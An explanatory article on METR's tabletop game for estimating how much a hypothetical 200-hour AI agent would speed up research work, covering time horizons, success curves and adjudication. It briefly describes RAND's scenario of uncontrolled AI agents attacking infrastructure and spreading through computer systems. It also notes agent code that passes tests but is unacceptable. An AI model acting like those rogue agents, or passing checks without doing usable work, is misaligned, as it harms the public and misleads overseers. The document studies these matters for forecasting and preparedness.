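# Project Simulation Exercises: Forecasting How Work Would Go With a Hypothetical Powerful AI Agent

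## What a project simulation exercise is

A project simulation exercise is a structured session in which staff work through a real project as if they had a particular AI system, more capable than any they can use today, and then estimate how much faster the work would go. The clearest published example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems. In early 2026, three METR researchers spent two hours playing themselves, keeping their current priorities but pretending to have an AI that could handle tasks that would take a skilled human about 200 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the best real systems at the time. According to Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who ran the game, most of them thought the pretend AI would make them three to five times faster.

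METR already measures AI systems on benchmarks, but a benchmark covers one task at a time, and a project combines many tasks with colleagues, reviews and waiting. Nobody can time a project done with a system that doesn't exist yet, so METR's staff pretended to have one. They tried to get from a claim about ability (the AI can do tasks of this kind) to a claim about pace (the paper would be out in March).

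A project simulation exercise has five parts. The first is a real project, so that participants know roughly how long each step takes and who has to approve it. The second is a description of what the imaginary AI agent can and can't do, so that all participants rate the same agent. The third is a simulated clock, which lets a short session represent a longer stretch of work. In METR's game, ten minutes of play represented about half a working day. The fourth is a way to judge whether the agent would have succeeded, since it doesn't exist. METR left the hard cases to a gamemaster, the person who runs the session. The fifth is a rating, in which participants estimate how much faster the work went than it would have otherwise.

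### Agents, time horizons and uplift

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. Two examples are the coding tools Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. A programmer can give either one a bug report, and it will look for the fault, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail.

Kwa described his imaginary agent mainly by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To find the number, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks and averages their successful times.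 It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes people t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A time horizon measures task length by how long the work takes people, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, so METR likens a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not an experienced employee. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded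 every time on around a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Estimates of long time horizons are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model used as the game's real-world baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The 200-hour horizon of the agent METR's staff pretended to have was therefore well beyond what METR could measure at the time. Increasing the time horizon by the same factor can also be a bigger step in difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes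 hardly differ in difficulty for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

For a project, the kind of task matters as much as its length. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, unlike much of a researcher's work. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's newer evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models came out "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier were clearly below it. OpenAI found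 that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite. There is therefore no known rate at which a longer time horizon speeds up a project, and participants in a project simulation are trying to guess that rate.

Players estimate uplift, which is how many times more work gets done, or how many times faster, with a given AI than with a stated baseline. If a team finishes in two days what would otherwise have taken six, the uplift is 3. METR's players compared the imaginary agent with the AI tools they already had in February 2026, not with working unaided. Suppose those tools already made them twice as fast as they would be with no AI. A further uplift of 3 would then make them six times as fast as with no AI, so quoting either the 3 or the 6 without its baseline would be misleading.

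Uplift on a whole project depends heavily on its serial bottlenecks, which are steps that must finish before the project can continue and that the agent cannot shorten. In a future project that Kwa sketched after the game, an AI company takes 14 days to review METR's findings before publication, however quickly the agent wrote them up. Such delays add to wall-clock time, which is elapsed calendar time, including nights and waiting. A job that someone starts at nine on Monday morning and finishes at five on Tuesday afternoon takes 32 hours of wall-clock time, though perhaps only 15 hours of work. An agent can cut the hours worked to almost nothing and still barely move the finishing date. If a project needs ten days of coding followed by fourteen days of review, making the coding instant would make the whole project only 1.7 times faster.

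### Preparing a team and informing a forecast

METR's job is to keep the public informed about AI. Kwa wrote that by late 2027 new models might appear so fast, and need so many new tests, that METR would struggle to keep even itself informed without effective help from AI. Kwa concluded that METR needed to work out new ways of using AI in advance rather than "reactively, as they become necessary". The players therefore used the game to learn what ways of working would emerge, where the work would get stuck, and how much faster they would be.

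For this purpose, a session succeeds if the team learns something it can act on, for instance that it should save long, well-defined jobs for the agent to do overnight. That advice applies whether the true speedup is a factor of two or six. Kwa wanted to repeat the game about once a month with different METR teams. He also suggested a version with a 50-hour agent to guide the next quarter's work, and said METR would have to run it before it went out of date.

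The second purpose is to produce evidence for forecasts. Kwa raised the idea of a later version about AI research and development, whose results "could inform timelines and takeoff models". Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. Takeoff models describe how fast progress would go once AI does much of the research that produces better AI. These models depend on an estimate of how much an AI of a given ability speeds up research, because faster research brings the next AI sooner, which speeds up research again. An error in that estimate therefore affects the whole forecast.

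A session that works well for the first purpose may be nearly useless for the second. METR's researchers study other organisations' models, so they may face different delays from a company that trains its own. Kwa was wary of the three-to-five figure even for METR. He thought optimism about how much the players would get done could have inflated it, expected it to vary a good deal between teams, and found the qualitative lessons more interesting. One session with three people can't establish whether the figure was inflated or how much it varies. The two purposes also call for somewhat different sessions. A team preparing for new tools gains from ambitious players who try everything the agent might allow, but such players are likely to push a forecast upwards. A forecaster would rather have many teams play under identical rules, though that would be a dull way for any one team to prepare.

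### How it differs from a crisis exercise

METR called its game a tabletop exercise, but most tabletop exercises about AI are different. The Day After AGI series, run by the US research organisation RAND, is a useful comparison because its sessions also last two hours and look 12 to 18 months ahead. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is, on one common definition, an AI that could perform every intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND publishes the results in reports that share the title *Infinite Potential*. The first, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), covers a scenario in which China announces a crash programme to build AGI while an American company claims to have built it already.

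Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. In each session, 10 to 16 participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which has to recommend a response to the President. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the group discusses what to do before anyone knows who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the group learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computer systems, and it has to advise the President again.

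RAND's analysts then search the notes for the judgements that most shaped the discussion, the capabilities the participants wished they had, and the response plans that someone ought to write in advance. In Robot Insurgency, the recommendations depended most on whom the group blamed. An attack by China seemed to call for an assertive response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan, whereas an attack by a rogue AI seemed to call for rapid cooperation with China. The participants did not think the United States could do both, so they considered it very important to be able to trace an attack quickly.

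Players in a project simulation do a compressed version of their ordinary jobs and don't choose policies. They use the AI as a tool, whereas in Robot Insurgency the AI is the emergency. RAND's participants mostly play someone else's role, though two of the four groups included current or former senior officials in roles they knew at first hand. RAND also has other groups draw on their own expertise without playing a role.

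The larger difference is in what the exercises produce. Rich Girven, who works on the RAND series, described its goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and a list of missing capabilities suits that goal. METR's first purpose was preparedness too, but its players also estimated how much faster METR's work would go with agents that have a 200-hour time horizon. Once such agents exist, METR can compare that estimate with the actual speedup. Recommendations for a crisis can't be tested in the same way, because the crisis may never happen.

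Both kinds of exercise simplify by keeping the rest of the world mostly unchanged. RAND tells participants to assume that technology and politics are otherwise much as they are today. In METR's game, only METR had the powerful agent, and the rest of the world stayed as it was in February 2026. This keeps a two-hour session manageable but leaves out how other people would adapt. For example, an outside reviewer with the same agent might well answer sooner.

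### The published record and its two forms

RAND has far more experience running simulation games than METR. Girven reported that by October 2025 his team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 participant-hours of play. The four Robot Insurgency sessions alone involved 50 people. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) drew on ten sessions with 119 participants for a later scenario about an AI-generated virus, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds. METR's game totaled about six participant-hours, with three people playing for two hours each. Kwa had tried the idea twice before, with one player each time.

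METR's session was a live game, in which people act out work they have not yet done. In the other form, the project replay, participants estimate how a project they have already finished would have gone with the hypothetical AI. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) used this form in interviews with five AI researchers, each of whom reviewed a project that had lasted at least a month. A second replay study had eight participants. Both samples are too small to give a reliable average, and Forethought found its five researchers through its authors' professional networks.

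One advantage of a replay over a live game is that the participants know how long the project took, so they only have to imagine how it would have gone with the agent. METR's players, in a live game, had to guess both how much they would get done in two days with the agent and how long the same work would have taken them without it. But someone who replays a finished project already knows which ideas worked, and will tend to picture the same steps going faster. Live players have to decide what to do next when the agent finishes in minutes something they had expected to spend the week on.

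## How the hypothetical agent is described

METR described its hypothetical agent in eight short points, three about the world and five about the AI. The most precise point is about verifiable tasks, whose success someone can check quickly and clearly, for example by running tests. The agent succeeds 50% of the time on verifiable tasks that would take a person 200 hours, and 80% of the time on those that would take 40 hours.

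### What METR told its players

Kwa limited those two figures to tasks about as messy as the average task in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's software tasks. Messiness is how far a task is from being clean, well specified and automatically checkable. HCAST tasks are much tidier than most office work. The description had no formula for less verifiable tasks, and the gamemaster decided how well the agent did on them.

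The agent had roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as AIs of early 2026, but at a higher level. Kwa called it "staggeringly good at verifiable tasks and decent at messy tasks". Those AIs had very uneven abilities. In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa wrote that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use (working a computer by looking at the screen) were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that gap stayed the same, an agent with a 200-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only two to five hours for visual computer use. The description didn't cover this, so a player who wanted the agent to click through a website had to guess or ask.

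Kwa specified the agent's speed separately because a time horizon doesn't determine it. The imaginary agent ran twice as fast as Claude Opus 4.6 in its fast mode, and METR could afford to run it at that speed. Kwa estimated that agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work overnight, which is about 12 human hours of work per hour if a night lasts from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. Assuming that METR could afford this kept the game simple, but it meant that players didn't have to decide whether a job was worth its cost.

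Kwa described the agent as writing as well as an entry-level METR employee, provided it had the relevant context. A new employee picks up context from meetings and casual conversations, but somebody has to give it to the agent. A player who asked for a draft report therefore also had to think about what the agent would need to know first.

In the scenario, METR's staff also had versions of Claude Code and Codex suited to a 200-hour agent, and some basic routines for managing projects with it. For everyone else, it was still February 2026. METR still had to evaluate that month's AIs, using the 2026 version of Inspect, a widely used program for running AI evaluations.

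This last stipulation leaves a lot out of the forecast, because the players estimated only how much faster they could do the work of February 2026. Once METR can use 200-hour agents, it will probably have to test agents at least that good, and testing them will be harder. An evaluation already takes METR one to two weeks of calendar time, with about 1,000 runs and a manual check for cheating. To time people on tasks hard enough for a 200-hour agent, METR would have to pay each of them for five working weeks or more. The players had the better tools but didn't have to do this harder work, which probably made their ratings too high as a forecast of METR's pace in 2027. Other omissions push the ratings down, such as the quicker replies METR might get from reviewers with agents of their own, and the better infrastructure it would have had time to build. Nobody has worked out the net effect of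 these omissions.

### From two success rates to a curve

Kwa gave success rates for only two task lengths, but with METR's usual formula those are enough to work out the rest. The formula has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. In its analysis of the modelling assumptions behind time horizons, METR (2026) gives the link between the two horizons as

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Kwa's agent the 80% horizon is 40 hours and h is 200 hours, so (1/4)^(1/β) has to equal 1/5. Taking logarithms gives β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86, and the curve is

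p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/200)^0.86)

Each time a task gets five times shorter, the agent's odds of success get four times better. They are 1 to 1 at 200 hours, 4 to 1 at 40 hours and 16 to 1 at 8 hours, which is a 94% chance of success. At 100 hours, the chance is about 65%. So if a player gives the agent 17 separate jobs that would each take a person a full day, it will typically get one wrong.

Kwa points out in a January note for METR that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. On this curve, the agent reaches 98% only on tasks shorter than about two hours and ten minutes. That figure is an extrapolation, because METR has too few tasks to measure success rates that high.

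The agent's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, which also makes it more reliable than a scaled-up version of the best real model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's standard fit gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, roughly a tenth as long. The table compares Kwa's agent with one that has the same 200-hour horizon at 50% but keeps that tenfold gap.

| Task length (human hours) | Kwa's agent (80% at 40 hours) | Tenfold gap (80% at 20 hours) |
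|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 87% |
| 40 | 80% | 72% |
| 100 | 65% | 60% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |

With the tenfold gap, the agent fails about twice as many day-long tasks, so a player would have to check its work that much more carefully. But there is a case for Kwa's choice, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the standard curve a good deal. When METR refitted it as though Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, a gap of a little more than fourfold.

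An agent that fails a long task is quite likely to fail it again on a second attempt, so the 50% success rate at 200 hours is not an independent chance on each try. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, in which repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

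The curve also doesn't show when during a task the agent goes wrong. Zhao proves that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is here, the same curve could come from agents whose risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant as they work. The timing matters for planning a day, because before going home a player can catch an agent that goes wrong in its first hour, but a late failure wastes the whole night.

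### What a 200-hour horizon rests on

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from a set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the imaginary agent's 200-hour horizon is more than six times as long as the longest task.

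The human times are also noisy. METR found that 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four. In a noisy list, the longest entries tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

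A handful of tasks can also move the result. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspected that the result was just sensitive to a few tasks.

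ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, asked what would happen if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction. An error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the 200-hour horizon of Kwa's agent could be anywhere from about 87 to 460 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore a better guide to how fast horizons grow than to what an agent with a particular horizon can do.

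Even if METR knew the human times exactly, it would still need to know how much harder a 200-hour task is for an AI than a 12-hour one. Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. METR has no tasks beyond 30 hours, where difficulty could flatten again or rise unusually steeply. Fithian recommends checking the relationship between difficulty and human time whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks.

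It is also unclear what counts as a 200-hour task. METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most jobs that take people months involve working with others. Kwa's January note for METR gives the example of an AI with a three-year horizon. It might be able to replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR has no tasks with repeated exchanges between the AI and a person, so Kwa concluded that "there is no right answer". The same ambiguity affects a 200-hour agent. One player might imagine checking in with it every afternoon and another leaving it alone for the equivalent of five weeks, so they would be rating different agents.

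Cotra wonders whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down at this length. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts that different people can do at once. If all long projects split cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work through a project of any size, with some managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. But to the extent that it does work, going from an 80-hour horizon to a 200-hour one would add less capability than you'd expect from the size of the increase.

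### When such an agent might arrive

METR expected 200-hour agents 12 to 18 months after the game, between February and August 2027. Going from 12 hours to 200 takes about four doublings. In January 2026, METR had estimated that horizons were doubling every 89 days based on models since 2024, every 131 days based on models since 2023, and every 196 days based on models since 2019. At the two faster rates, reaching 200 hours would take about 12 and 17.5 months, which closely matches METR's range. At the slowest rate, it would take until spring 2028.

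METR's update of November 2026 is roughly in line with that expectation. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, reaching 200 hours would take another 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months. That puts the date at the end of July 2027, near the late end of METR's range. If the 40 hours were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date would move about four months earlier or later. By then, public models had nearly caught up with the 50-hour agent that Kwa had suggested for a follow-up game.

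The uneven profile has also lasted. In one of METR's new tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America links this kind of weakness to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. The method has worked well for coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

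The hypothetical agent, which Kwa compares to an entry-level employee, may still be more capable than public models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee. That standard may well be stricter than the one METR would apply to a new hire's draft.

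Horizons also seem to be far shorter on the work that staff hand over to AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If a gap of 33 applied to Kwa's agent, its 80% horizon would shrink from 40 hours to about 73 minutes. The ratio is rough, because Naam derived the METR-style horizons from a different index of AI ability. Critics have also noted that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the measured horizons understate the models' ability. Still, even a gap a tenth as large would cut the agent's 80% horizon to about 12 hours, and the players were imagining their own jobs at METR, which are much messier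 than HCAST tasks.

People close to METR have found the horizon hard to forecast. When the longest measured horizon was under three hours, ten METR staff in an informal poll gave an average 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. The horizon had passed 32 hours by November, if "about a working week" means 40 hours. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed over 100 hours. The November figure is close to the top of the January range and well below the March guess, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

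Outside experts were much more cautious about the longer run. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Yet the same experts gave only an even chance that any model's 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Kwa's agent has an 80% horizon of 40 hours. Models would reach that in June 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from the Mythos figure, but someone who shares the experts' view would regard METR's game as being about the 2030s.

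When METR's staff played the game, the hypothetical agent's 200-hour time horizon was about 17 times as long as that of the best public model. By November, it was only about five times as long. A team that reuses the description now would have to choose a new baseline, and its ratings would not be comparable with METR's ratings of three to five.

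## How the simulated days are run and the agent's success is judged

The three players in METR's game were a manager and two researchers, and Kwa was the gamemaster. A team that wanted to repeat the session would need two hours, a shared spreadsheet and this timetable:

| Real time | What the players do | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Choose which goals to work on | None |
| 5 minutes | Morning standup (a short meeting about who is doing what) | Start of day 1 |
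| 10 minutes | Morning's work | 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. |
| 5 minutes | Afternoon standup | Early afternoon |
| 10 minutes | Afternoon's work and overnight agent runs | 2 p.m. to 5 p.m., then the night |
| 5 minutes | Observations from the day | End of day 1 |
| 35 minutes | The same five steps again | Day 2 |
| 35 minutes | Debrief | None |

During the work blocks, all the players type into the spreadsheet at once. For each simulated hour, they enter what they and their agents are doing, and they consult the gamemaster when they need to. In the section Kwa published, Nate Rush, a player, is prompting a future version of Claude to improve METR's systems for collecting data from people.

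In Kwa's summary of the rules, each block is five hours of work, but by the clock times in the schedule, the morning block lasts four hours and the afternoon block three. The two days therefore total 20 hours under the summary and 14 under the schedule, so a team repeating the game should choose one or the other.

### What an hourly record can show

Each simulated hour of the morning gets two and a half minutes of play, during which a player can decide what to hand to an agent and what to do meanwhile. The standups give players a chance to notice that one of them is waiting for another. The afternoon block is more crowded because it covers three working hours and a 16-hour night. Players therefore have the least time to think about the longest agent runs, whose outcomes are the hardest to guess.

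The record is too coarse to show how people divide their attention within an hour. Kwa set the agent's speed at about 12 human hours of work per hour, so it would finish a one-hour job in five minutes. A researcher running several agents might have to stop reading every few minutes to deal with a new result, then find their place again. Kwa noted that the players could switch tasks from hour to hour, but that simulating switches every few minutes would require finer time resolution. If those interruptions slow researchers down substantially, the ratings are too high. But a researcher who used the five-minute waits to work on a second project would get more done than the spreadsheet shows.

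The players also had to guess how fast they would work. Someone who enters "read the agent's report" for the hour from ten to eleven has assumed that an hour is enough, and can't check this because there is no real report to read. Knowing their own jobs helps, though perhaps less than you'd expect. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a US research organisation that runs wargames. Sepinsky argued that the main limit on a wargame's accuracy is that people can't predict their own future decisions, even when the players are the real decision-makers.

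### Ruling on the agent's work

After Kwa published the game, a reader asked how anyone could tell what a 200-hour agent could do. Kwa answered that the gamemaster watched the spreadsheet constantly and asked players to explain their actions. For each action, Kwa mentally estimated how many hours a person would need, based on how long similar jobs had taken METR's staff, and compared that with the agent's time horizon. For jobs as clean as METR's benchmark tasks, Kwa applied the two success rates from the agent's description, adding that a 200-hour job would succeed half the time "or have ~1 big mistake on average". For messier jobs, the player made a quick intuitive judgement and checked it with Kwa.

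In an invented example, a player tells an agent at 2 p.m. to rebuild a data pipeline, and Kwa remembers that a similar one took METR's staff 100 hours. The agent would need a little over eight hours, so the player would have the result the next morning. On the success curve for Kwa's agent, a clean job of that length has about a 65% chance of success. Kwa then decides whether the pipeline works and the player moves on, or whether it contains a serious mistake and the player spends part of day 2 finding and fixing it.

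A 50% chance of success and an average of one big mistake are slightly different rules. If big mistakes happen at random at a rate of one per 200 hours, the agent will finish a 200-hour job without one about 37% of the time. The same rate gives 82% for a 40-hour job, very close to Kwa's 80%. The rules differ more in what the player ends up with. A failed job may be worth nothing, but a job with one big mistake may be nearly finished and need only an afternoon of repair, if somebody notices the mistake.

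Without dice, a gamemaster also needs another way to turn a 65% chance into a yes or a no. If the gamemaster always picked the more likely outcome, the agent would succeed at every job with better than even odds. Ten jobs with an 80% chance of success each would all succeed, when on average two should fail. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, describes a referee who rules by averages, recording 25 hits when a naval gun fires 100 rounds that each have a 25% chance of hitting. That is reasonable for 100 rounds, but a player in METR's game might start only two or three very long jobs, and one failure could spoil both simulated days. The UK government's *Wargaming Handbook* warns that moving results towards the average can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

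### The abandoned messiness score

Kwa did use random rolls in an earlier version of the game. For each action, Kwa scored the job's messiness from 0 to 5, used the score to convert the human time into an effective length, and rolled to see whether the agent succeeded. The formula that Kwa posted was

effective length = human time / 2^messiness

This can't be right as written, because dividing makes messy jobs shorter and therefore easier. A 20-hour job with a messiness of 3 would count as two and a half hours, and the agent would succeed 98% of the time. Kwa presumably meant to multiply:

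effective length = human time × 2^messiness

That correction is an inference, but it fits METR's own data. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, scored tasks on 16 features that make work messy. For each additional feature, agents' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

With the corrected formula, the 20-hour job counts as 160 hours, and the agent's chance of success falls from about 88% to about 55%. The table gives the result for every score, using the success curve of the 200-hour agent.

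| Messiness | Effective length of a 20-hour job | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 88% |
| 1 | 40 hours | 80% |
| 2 | 80 hours | 69% |
| 3 | 160 hours | 55% |
| 4 | 320 hours | 40% |
| 5 | 640 hours | 27% |

Kwa said the score was too cumbersome to keep using with three players who each took 16 or more actions, and was subjective anyway. At 16 actions each, Kwa would have had to make 48 rulings in 40 minutes of simulated work, or one every 50 seconds. Each ruling would have required understanding the action, estimating the human hours, scoring the messiness, doing the arithmetic and rolling.

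A spreadsheet could take over the last two steps. If a player enters the human hours t and the messiness m, a formula can work out the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t × 2^m / 200)^0.86)

and a random number can settle the outcome. The subjectivity would remain. Two sensible people could easily disagree by a point about how messy a job is, and around the middle of the scale one point changes the chance of success by about 14 percentage points. The factor of two per point is also a guess. But the score does have the advantage that the guess is written down, so someone who thinks messiness matters more can change the factor and see what happens.

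### Mistakes that take time to find

One reader thought the gamemaster's power over hard-to-check tasks could change the game's conclusions. When the reader let Claude Opus run experiments with only high-level feedback, the results often looked fine, but the low-level details included very poor decisions that nobody could have spotted from the final output. By the time the reader was satisfied with an experiment, much of the speedup was gone. The reader expected checking to take longer as tasks became more complex, and thought it might become a huge bottleneck for hard-to-verify work.

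A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a job takes a player 40 hours with the tools of February 2026 but only 8 hours with the imaginary agent, mostly spent writing instructions and reading results, for an uplift of 5. If the player needs another 6 hours to find and fix a mistake that didn't show in the results, the uplift drops to 2.9. One generous ruling can therefore change a job's uplift by as much as the full width of the players' three-to-five range.

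Evidence suggests that mistakes of this kind are common, even in work that a computer can test. In March 2026, METR looked at code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR pointed out that the agents might have done better with human feedback, but giving feedback takes human time too. A gamemaster who counted passing the tests as success would have credited these agents with about twice as much usable work as they produced.

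Kwa's replies explained how the rulings worked, but not how much time they allowed for checking. The original account of the game gives a partial answer. If agents remain less than perfectly reliable, Kwa expects their most valuable output to be evidence that their code does what the person asked for. This could include tests, notes on where the agent carried out each line of the design and, in extreme cases, a formal proof. The reader wasn't sure that would be enough, and thought it would depend on the field. Such evidence probably helps most when someone has written down exactly what the code should do, but a badly chosen experiment can still be worthless even if the code follows its design perfectly.

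The players imagined spending a lot of their time on checking. Mistakes are harder to account for, because they take up time in the game only if the gamemaster thinks of them. Nobody has the agent's actual output to examine, and the game ends after two simulated days, so a mistake that would have been discovered in the third week doesn't slow the players down. A gamemaster also can't assume that a longer horizon solves this problem. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa had warned that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes more work.

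Better evidence on messy work has appeared since the game. A gamemaster judging an agent's design for a new evaluation could now start from the poor results that Kinniment and colleagues reported for that kind of work, whereas Kwa had to rely much more on intuition in early 2026.

### Free judgement and fixed rules

People who run military wargames have long argued about this problem. The UK government distinguishes four methods of adjudication. In free adjudication, the adjudicators decide what happens using their professional judgement and experience. In rigid adjudication, rules and data fixed in advance determine the result. In semi-rigid adjudication, the adjudicator starts with the rules but can change or overrule the outcome. In consensual adjudication, the players and adjudicators decide together. Kwa's abandoned version was close to rigid, apart from the messiness score. The version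 METR played was mostly free, with two success rates as a guide and a little consensus when players proposed their own rulings.

This roughly follows the handbook's advice to use fixed rules for clear, easily defined problems and human judgement for "soft" ones. Free adjudication can also handle actions that no rule-writer thought of, which is useful when players are trying to invent new ways of working. Turnitsa objects that it takes the referees a lot of time and leaves plenty of room for their opinions and biases.

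Those biases matter more when the subject is new. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the usual methods become unreliable when a game explores a problem people have little experience with or data on, partly because people mistakenly believe that adjudicators are impartial when they are the dominant players. The UK government's handbook also warns about dominant adjudicators, especially in games whose main output is the players' decisions and beliefs. METR's uplift figure is that kind of output. The players' estimates of how much they got done depended on what Kwa had let their agents do, so the three ratings are less independent than they look.

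The more qualitative lessons should suffer less. Pete Pellegrino, who leads wargame adjudication at the US Naval War College, told the forum described by Burns and colleagues that anyone who concentrates on the adjudicated results instead of the players' decisions is watching the wrong thing. For example, a player's decision to save long jobs for the night makes sense whether the agent finishes 60% or 90% of them, but the completion rate would greatly change how much work the players have the next morning and how much uplift they report.

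Pellegrino also thinks judgement and rules differ less than they seem to, because experts follow rules too. Those rules are in their heads, come from personal experience and vary a good deal between experts. His adjudicators usually annoy the players, who have expertise of their own and expect different results. In one large game, the adjudicators received an average of 683 orders per move. With two moves a day, they get about two hours for each. Another US Navy group plays by email and gives its adjudicators two weeks per move, after which a lead adjudicator checks that they can defend and explain their decisions. Kwa had no such check during METR's game and has published only part of the spreadsheet, so readers can't work out what the ratings would have been under stricter rulings.

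Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the development of AI, has used both approaches. Its designers spent the project's first two years on free-form play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports that players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, so the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or picture of how the world works. The facilitator sometimes used a random number generator. This format let the designers explore many scenarios, but the games differed so much that patterns were hard to find.

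In 2019 the designers added more structure. Eight players took fixed roles in the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. AI research followed a technology tree, so players had to develop earlier technologies before they could start on later ones. Each organisation divided a limited supply of AI talent among its projects and rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. With these constraints, patterns began to appear. In almost all the games, for example, players kept pursuing more advanced AI even after earlier advances had proved destabilising.

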